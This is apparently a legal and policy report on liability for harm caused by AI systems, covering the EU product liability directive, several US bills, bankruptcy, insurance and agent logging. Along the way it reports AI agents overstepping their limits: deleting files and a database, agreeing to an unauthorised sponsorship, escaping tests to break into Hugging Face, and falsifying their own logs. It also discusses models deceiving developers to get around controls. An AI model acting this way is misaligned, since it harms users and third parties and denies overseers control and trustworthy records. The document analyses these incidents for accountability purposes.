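The second case is the agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while organizing a desktop. The directive covers private photographs, and erasing them during that task looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court might presume a defect. If a specialist charges €600 to recover the files, the owner can claim the full amount. If the files can't be recovered, the owner may get less, because most of their value is sentimental and compensation for that depends on national law. The directive would not cover pictures that the owner also used for a business.

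The directive covers psychological harm from a chatbot, the hardest of the three cases, if a doctor certifies damage that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. A user with a diagnosed depressive illness could qualify, but not one who was merely upset. This is more generous than the New York rule, under which the gambling app's users lost because they had no physical injury.

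The developer could object that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's top court held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A family would have to argue that the defect lay in the chatbot's design, such as a safeguard that fails in long conversations. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar distinction, and European courts may have the same trouble applying it.

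Causation also remains difficult to prove. As in American cases, statistics could show that a chatbot caused some extra deaths without showing that it was a "likely" cause of any particular one, so the family would still need evidence from the conversation itself.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did.

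The proposal would have helped victims whom the product directive leaves out, including companies and job applicants discriminated against by AI. It also covered businesses that use AI, and a July 2024 revision increased their responsibility, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. But the publisher would have gained only a little, because it would still have had to prove fault, and the disclosure rule applied only to "high-risk" systems, which a mailbox agent probably is not.

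The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and Euronews (2025) reported in July that the withdrawal was final. The timing raised suspicion because US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was already in trouble, though American opposition may have played a part. Bird & Bird reports that EU governments had shown little interest and that some people doubted the proposal was needed once the product directive covered software.

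Axel Voss, a German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to Kroet (2025). He also warned that national rules would diverge. Industry groups welcomed the decision, according to HR Policy Global's *EU*.

The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

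Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act regulates companies but does not provide compensation for the people they harm. The objection that the two liability directives overlapped is right about injuries to private individuals, but not about discrimination or a company's lost files.

### Which countries are ready

Four days before the deadline, many member states are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The industry federation BDI had objected to including software. Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

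The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the last presumption, and Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a company, because directives bind states and not private parties. The victim can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law permits. If that fails, the remaining option is to sue the state for the compensation that a timely law would have provided.

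## Which liability rules are proposed in the United States, and how would they treat the recorded cases?

The United States has no counterpart to the European directive. Since 2025, members of Congress and campaigners have drafted at least half a dozen laws that would change who pays for harm by AI systems, but none had passed by early December 2026. The proposals differ most on whether a developer that took reasonable care should still have to pay.

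### Strict liability or negligence

The standard economic comparison of negligence and strict liability comes from Steven Shavell (1980). If courts judge care accurately, both rules make a company equally careful. Under negligence, it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because skipping one would make it liable. Under strict liability, it takes the same precautions because it pays for every accident. But the harm that reasonable care does not prevent falls on the victims under negligence and on the company under strict liability.

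The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Suppose each run of a cybersecurity test is worth $300 to a developer, and even a well-isolated run causes outsiders an average loss of $500. Under negligence, a careful developer pays none of that $500, so it keeps running the test, and each run leaves society $200 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for those losses, so it would stop. A court could in theory find that running the test at all was careless, but courts mostly examine how carefully a defendant acted and seldom consider how often.

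The main objection to strict liability is that it can also stop useful activities. Suppose each run produces another $400 in benefits for other people, for instance because the developer publishes findings that help everyone secure their agents. The run is now worth $700 in total, more than the $500 in harm, but a strictly liable developer still stops because it receives only $300 of the benefits and must pay for all the harm. Nobody has measured these benefits or harms for AI, so the economic argument alone cannot settle the choice.

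Strict liability has a clearer advantage when the company understands the risk much better than a judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, includes a finding that the largest developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results. A company that pays for every accident has reason to look for precautions that no court would think of. It also has less reason to avoid testing, because its liability doesn't depend on whether it was careless. Victims could still use an internal report to prove causation or seek punitive damages, however.

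But the businesses that use AI agents also control some of the risk. In the mailbox example, the studio decides what the agent may delete and whether to keep backups, and it will be less careful about both if the developer always pays. Pearson (2026) would protect end users with a "negligence shield" because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. That is a good reason to protect an office manager who could not have foreseen what the agent would do, but a weak reason to protect a business that gave the agent unrestricted deletion rights.

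### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. Under the modern test, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railroad car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the company that shipped it, because careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its models' intrusions, which likewise weighs against strict liability. The very common use of chatbots also weighs against it, although only a few companies train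 the most capable models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that AI development resembles blasting and that the most powerful companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. The second point is a reason to enforce negligence law more strictly, because the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities concerns danger that remains after reasonable care. A better argument in the paper is that victims cannot prove what is hidden inside a developer's laboratory. The institute proposes that state legislatures declare AI development abnormally dangerous, which would avoid the common-law test.

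### The case for leaving the law alone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both support the White House's preference for lawsuits over new safety rules. Eastland reports that President Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control. When the White House task force told companies in October to report incidents and repair the harm, it threatened consequences but did not specify any.

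Existing law covers a good deal. Negligence applies to a company's tests as well as its products, and one court has treated a chatbot app as a product. But waiting for judges to fill the gaps is slow. In 2025 *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, suggested that *Garcia* and *Raine* could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. The parties have since settled *Garcia*, and *Raine* is on hold. A settlement may compensate the family involved, but it sets no precedent for later cases. Judges are also unlikely to abandon the limits on recovering purely financial loss, which affect many claims over AI agents.

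Others want a narrower protection, under which developers would not be liable when other people misuse their models. A 2005 federal statute gives gun makers similar protection by blocking most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. One argument for protecting AI developers is that a language model has far more lawful uses than a gun, and its developer cannot know every user's plans. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and refuse some of them, while a gun maker cannot see what happens after a sale. The case for protection is therefore stronger for models that people download. The Institute for Law & AI, however, warned senators in 2023 that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse. Protection against liability for misuse would not help OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because nobody misused the agents involved.

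### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley asked why parents could sue the maker of a defective toy car but not an AI company, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Claims over design or warnings would require proof of carelessness, but a developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care".

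A claimant who sues over careless design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. The bill does not clearly apply this requirement to strict liability claims, so claimants would probably try to avoid it by suing under strict liability. The bill defines "design" to include testing, auditing and unexpected behavior, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection that design claims distract juries from poor testing.

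The bill's biggest change may be its list of recoverable losses, which includes financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress. Negligence law rarely compensates strangers for these losses. But only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals can sue. Federal statutes usually use "individual" to mean a human being, so the publisher and Hugging Face probably could not sue. The drafters may not have intended this, because the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

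A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it, unless the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In that case, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. The studio in the mailbox example would therefore not face a federal claim while the developer was solvent, however careless it had been with permissions. If the developer went bankrupt, the studio could owe the full amount, and its right to recover that money from the developer would be worth little. The publisher could still sue the studio for negligence under state law.

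Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, criticizes the bill for relying on chatbot cases in which no court had found anyone liable. This is a fair criticism of the bill's opening findings, one of which states that chatbots exploited teenagers who later died. It is a weaker criticism of the liability rules, because every claimant would still have to prove a case. The blog also notes that the bill contains no separate claim for manufacturing defects, but claimants would lose little because that category fits AI poorly.

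The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

### A shield for developers and a federal duty of care

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from claims over mistakes its system makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and document its known limits. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. According to NBC News, the protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

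Lummis's office argued that developers face "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools". The bill makes sense when the professional can catch the mistake, as a lawyer can by looking up a cited case. But an agent that takes many steps unobserved may delete a client's files before the professional notices a mistake, so the bill makes less sense for such agents.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, released a discussion draft in March 2026 that takes the opposite approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that both developers and deployers would have a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Negligence law already imposes much the same duty, so the draft would mainly make it federal law. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it would give the studio an ordinary duty to set sensible permissions.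 Developers would also remain liable for defective designs and unreasonably dangerous products, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026).

### Bills written after the break-ins

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

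News reports describe the standard differently. Roll Call reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, while Stanciuc writes that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. Recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a serious risk. Failing to set reasonable limits is much closer to negligence, which is easier to prove.

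Under a recklessness standard, a case over the Hugging Face attack would depend on what OpenAI's managers knew. Prosecutors could point out that OpenAI quickly resumed testing after the first warning signs. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaws it knew about before resuming, which is hard to describe as disregarding the risk. A victim who can already sue for negligence would gain little from having to prove recklessness. The bill would matter more in criminal law, because the existing hacking statute requires intentional access.

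Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, suggested amending that statute to let victims sue developers and deployers when an agent attacks them. He would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, so Hugging Face would still have to prove fault.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further with the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue over what AI agents do.

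This would suit victims like Hugging Face, who never chose to use the agent and cannot inspect how its developer tested it. But a strict rule still has to define which harms count. An agent that finds the publisher a cheaper printing company costs the old one money, and few people would want the developer to pay for that loss. One solution is to limit liability to acts that would be wrongful if a person did them, as Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would allow.

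### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two bills for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make the largest developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning one of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
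- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

A victim would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Every large developer that contributed to the model could owe the whole award and could not shift that cost to a customer by contract. Deployers and users would be exempt under this bill but still liable under other laws.

The bill's threshold is very high. The mailbox agent would have to delete files at about 20,800 studios within a year, at a loss of $48,000 each, to reach $1 billion, even if the entire loss counted as property damage. An accident that killed 99 people would also fall below the threshold, leaving its victims with ordinary law. A threshold protects small companies and everyday products from strict liability, but victims of harm just below it need compensation as much as those just above it.

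Deaths within a 12-month period count together, so a chatbot linked to many separate suicides could qualify. Each family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused their relative's death.

The bill has an odd rule for downloadable models. A developer that releases a model's weights, the settings that let anyone run it, is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm for five years. The general rule has no foreseeability condition or time limit. A court could read this as a lighter rule for downloadable models, which would reward developers for choosing the form of release that Ramakrishnan considers harder to control.

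The institute's product liability bill covers smaller losses. It would define the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would still decide whether a model was defective under each state's existing law, but they would also consider how well the developer had tested it and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and courts could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer.

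This second bill does not exempt deployers. If the model was defective and a deployer's conduct contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the whole award from the deployer. The bill also treats harmful output as part of the product, which removes the distinction Judge Conway drew in *Garcia* between an app's design and its ideas. Developers would challenge that provision under the First Amendment.

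### Three cases under each rule

The table shows how each rule would apply to three cases: Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Hugging Face incurred costs after the break-in, and a teenager died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Several entries are tentative because sponsors may still change the discussion drafts and no court has interpreted any of the proposals.

| Rule | Replit deletion | Hugging Face break-in | Chatbot death |
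|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Replit, if it broke its contract and the contract does not limit the claim | OpenAI, if it was careless and the law recognizes the losses | The developer, if carelessness or a defect caused the death |
| AI LEAD Act | Replit, if a careless design or a defect caused the loss | Probably nobody, because a company cannot sue | The developer, if a careless design, poor warning or defect caused the death |
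| RISE Act | No change, as no licensed professional was serving a client | No change | No change |
| Blackburn draft | Replit, if it failed to prevent foreseeable harm | OpenAI, on the same proof | The developer, on the same proof and causation |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody, because the agent hacked nothing | OpenAI, for reckless design or deployment | Nobody, because there was no hacking |
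| CLAIM Act draft | Unclear, because Lemkin was a customer and not a third party | OpenAI, if its agents caused the harm, even with reasonable care | Doubtful, unless the chatbot counts as an agent |
| Catastrophic harm bill | Nobody | Nobody, because the losses were too small | Nobody, unless the developer's models caused at least 100 deaths in a year |
| Model product liability bill | Replit or the underlying model's developer, if there was a defect and the law recognizes the loss | OpenAI, if a model under test counts as a product and was defective | The developer, if a defect caused the death |

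The standard of fault matters less in these three cases than one would expect from the political debate about it. Lemkin has evidence that a safer design was feasible. Hugging Face has OpenAI's account of the warning signs, so the harder questions are whether it can sue and whether its costs count as a recoverable loss. A bereaved family would have to prove causation under every rule that offers them compensation.

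Strict liability would make the most difference if an agent escaped from a test that its developer had isolated as well as anyone knew how. A victim in Hugging Face's position would then have no negligence claim, but could recover under a rule like Trahan's.

### Preemption

Congress can override state liability law, a power called preemption. A federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, as the AI LEAD Act would, or it can stop states from adding anything.

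In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum.

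Ordinary negligence law would probably survive, because it applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. A state law that declared model development abnormally dangerous would be an obvious target. California's ban on defendants arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm is less clear, because it applies to both developers and users.

The wording of a federal statute can determine whether victims may sue at all. The statute on medical devices overrides differing state "requirements". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this word included the duties that judges enforce in negligence cases, so a patient injured by a burst catheter could not sue its maker over a design that federal regulators had approved. The statute on prescription drugs had no comparable clause, and a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a claim by a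 musician who had lost her arm after an injection of an approved drug.

A bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 could raise the same question. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. No text was public at the time. If the final version overrides state "requirements", a developer whose model passed federal review could argue that the law bars negligence suits against it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has drafted a statute that avoids this problem by expressly preserving state common law while giving developers one national set of rules.

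The White House wants liability to keep AI companies careful, but in March it was also working with Republican leaders on a bill to preempt state AI laws, according to PYMNTS. These aims are compatible only if the bill preserves ordinary tort claims.

Bills that have not passed when a new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. None appears to have announced plans to do so. Observers considered the Great American AI Act unlikely to pass the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The RISE Act needs a new sponsor because Lummis did not seek reelection in 2026. Durbin, who sponsored the AI LEAD Act with Hawley, did not run again either, but Hawley could reintroduce that bill himself.

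## What should be in place before more autonomous systems cause larger losses?

No liability rule can make a company pay more than its assets and insurance can cover. That limit hardly matters when an agent deletes a client's scans, but it could leave large losses uncompensated when agents run payment systems or power grids.

### Why damages do not deter the largest risks

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion loss. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is far smaller than the expected harm:

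expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected liability = 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million

Society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than $1 billion, but the developer would save money only if the precaution cost less than $10 million. The developer could easily pay for smaller losses, but it is judgment-proof against this one, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Real developers are probably more careful than the calculation implies, because their executives value their reputations and would also have to live through the disaster.

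Strict liability does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a developer faces $10 million in expected liability, and a precaution that costs $8 million would halve the risk. A strictly liable developer would skip the precaution because it would save only $5 million. Under negligence, the developer would pay for it, because taking the precaution could let it escape liability and save the full $10 million. This effect, which Steven Shavell described in 1986, depends on courts judging correctly which precautions are reasonable.

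### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

A company can run out of money without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle *Garcia* and several similar lawsuits. Investors once valued it at $1 billion. When it filed, it had $50 million to $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

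The lawsuits against Character.AI were probably not the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities". According to the chief executive's declaration, which the article also cites, the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have been in serious trouble even if nobody had sued, so the case is weak evidence that liability ruins AI companies.

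When a company files for bankruptcy, lawsuits against it automatically pause. People with injury claims usually have no collateral, so they are paid after secured lenders and the lawyers and bankers who run the case. If $15 million were left for $60 million of such claims, each claimant would get a quarter of what they were owed, and a family with a $10 million award would receive $2.5 million.

At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the app, and Disney bid $20 million for a license and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the first bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids therefore total $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's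 debts. The court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

The new owner does not expect to pay for old injuries. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November requires a court finding that it is not liable for users' interactions with the app that predate the sale. Such orders do not always bind people who knew nothing about their claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court let drivers sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches because the old company had not warned them about the defect before its bankruptcy sale.

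The families who sued early also had the advantage of a rich co-defendant. Garcia had also sued Google, which paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that brought back the app's founders, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A claimant without such a co-defendant has to rely on the bankrupt company's remaining money and any insurance it has.

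### Making small accidents pay for large risks

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors liability without proof of fault, wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He would use punitive damages, which courts now reserve for especially bad conduct. He explained the method to Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*:

1. The court sets a threshold above which no company could realistically pay. Weil's paper used $1 trillion, but he told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. A developer could raise the threshold by showing that it can buy more cover.
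2. A claimant sues over a smaller accident that could have gone much worse.
3. The jury estimates the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected when it trained and released the system.
4. The court spreads that expected harm over the smaller accidents that the developer can pay for.
5. It puts more of the total on accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger risk.

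In the trillion-dollar example, the developer escapes $990 million of the expected harm. If its system also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a smaller accident first, punitive damages of $4.95 billion for that accident ($990 million ÷ 0.2) would make the developer bear the whole expected cost. But if the chance is only 1 in 20, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, about twice what the developer owns. With these numbers, the method works only if the smaller accident is at least about 100 times as likely as the disaster. Weil accepts, in the discussion of his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that his framework would work poorly if such "warning shots" are rare.

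The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of accident he has in mind, because better isolation would have prevented it and would also make a worse escape less likely. The mailbox deletion does not fit, because a recoverable folder would have saved the scans but would not help keep a more capable agent under control.

Many people doubt that a court could estimate the risk. Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and about $80 billion from the second. Nearly the whole award would depend on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. If the jury accepted an expert's estimate of 1 in a billion, the $80 billion would fall to $80 million.

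Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that their awards need only be roughly right on average. Large errors in both directions still weaken deterrence for a company that can go bankrupt, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. If a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $20 billion, the average award is $10 billion, but a developer worth $10 billion would pay only $5 billion on average.

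The US Constitution is an even greater obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be valid. If Hugging Face proved $1 million in losses, that guideline would allow about $9 million, not $4.95 billion. The Court has been more flexible about harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and most of the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people.

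Weil concedes that current law also requires malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for basing the calculation on uninsurable harm that never happened. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but it could not override the Supreme Court's limits. It could instead charge developers a fee based on risk, but a regulator would then have to estimate that risk.

A multibillion-dollar award for a small accident would also give developers a powerful reason to hide such accidents, so Weil's proposal would need strong reporting rules to work. Weil acknowledges a related danger, that developers might work hard to prevent warning shots while doing little to prevent the catastrophe itself.

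### Insurance

Insurance can pay for losses that would bankrupt a company but not its insurer, but ordinary business policies have started to exclude AI. In 2025 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, drafted optional clauses that remove harm from generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have been able to add them since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It applies to almost any use of AI.

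The studio in the mailbox example could easily overestimate its insurance coverage. Even without an AI exclusion, its general liability policy would probably not pay for the scans, because standard policies have long stated that electronic data is not tangible property. The studio would need a professional liability or cyber policy, and would have to check that for exclusions too.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from a startup called Armilla, which pay when a model performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another startup, ties cover for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. An insurer that charged less for agents with an undo function would reward that precaution before any loss occurred.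 But insurers set prices using past claims and the amount of activity that produced them, and there isn't yet good data on either for agents.

Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not train or release an advanced system until an insurer agreed to cover it, which would give a more cautious company a say in the decision. However, an insurer's liability is limited too. If the developer in the trillion-dollar example bought a $10 billion policy, the insurer's expected payment for the disaster would be only $10 million. Together, the developer and insurer would face $20 million of expected liability for $1 billion of expected harm.

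Compulsory insurance would do more for victims of ordinary accidents. If the law had required the studio to carry $100,000 of insurance without an AI exclusion, the publisher could collect its $48,000 even after the studio went bankrupt. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance for the same reason.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 goes further by making American nuclear companies insure one another. Each nuclear power site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves any further compensation to Congress.

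A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. About 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If five developers each promised $3 billion, the pool would provide $15 billion, or 1.5% of a $1 trillion loss. The pool might be more useful for giving developers a reason to check on each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI developers can recognize a badly run test better than most regulators can, and they might look harder for one if a rival's mistake could cost them $3 billion.

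### Records of what agents did

Victims often need records that only the developer or deployer can keep. Yao would make the log of an agent's actions the main evidence in these cases, because it can show where the agent went beyond what its user had authorized. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, a full log would have shown his original request, the message accepting the price and that he approved nothing in between. Yao reports that Heyneman ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend, so those entries could have affected who bore a real loss.

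A useful log would record each instruction and who gave it, the agent's permissions, every command it ran and the result, and any human approval. It would also record which version of the model was running, because developers replace models often. Much of this can be stored without copying private messages. To prove that the mailbox agent deleted the scans, the publisher needs the file names, the time and the command, but not the text of the studio's mail.

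An agent should not be able to falsify its own log, as some agents did during the Hugging Face attack. A developer can guard against this by sending each entry to a separate system that the agent cannot reach. The developer can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if anyone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. This makes tampering visible, but it does not reveal actions the agent never recorded.

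American law generally requires companies to keep such logs only once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the developer routinely erases logs after 30 days and the publisher discovers its loss after six weeks, the developer has probably broken no rule. Courts impose serious penalties for lost electronic records mainly when a company destroyed them to keep them from the other side. Requiring companies to keep logs for a fixed period would close this gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of "high-risk" systems for at least six months, but legislators have postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and a mailbox agent is probably not high-risk.

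Bankruptcy can also put evidence at risk. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI's data, and that they say 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The company has promised not to transfer minors' accounts or data to the buyer. That protects the children's privacy, but their conversations may be the only evidence for families who have not sued yet. The bankruptcy court could protect both interests by ordering someone to keep a sealed copy until the deadline for bringing claims has passed.

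Logs do not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, never learned its operator's name. Agents could carry identifiers that work like license plates. Websites would see a number, and a registry would give a court the owner's name when someone had a plausible claim. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

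Identifiers work best for companies that intend to follow the rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed, so a website checking for a valid identifier might have received somebody else's. A record of every outgoing connection from the developer's network would be more useful for agents that escape.

### Reporting and audit laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

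These laws cover only a small part of the harm in the public record. Character Technologies earned far less than the $500 million a year at which California's strictest duties begin. California's definition of an incident also leaves out most agent failures, because it mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. One broader category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behavior.

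The Hugging Face attack might fit that category, and if so, the length of the deadline would have mattered. OpenAI's staff discovered on July 5 that someone or something had taken over an internal service. California's 15-day rule would have required a report by July 20, a week after the attack ended, while a 72-hour rule would have required one by July 8, three days before it began. Officials could hardly have stopped the attack in three days, but California would now have a dated record of what OpenAI knew. That would be valuable evidence in the state's lawsuit, which depends heavily on ignored warning signs.

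European rules describe this kind of event more directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so it would have had until July 25 to report. It is doubtful whether the Act covers the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage, but the other model in the attack was already on sale.

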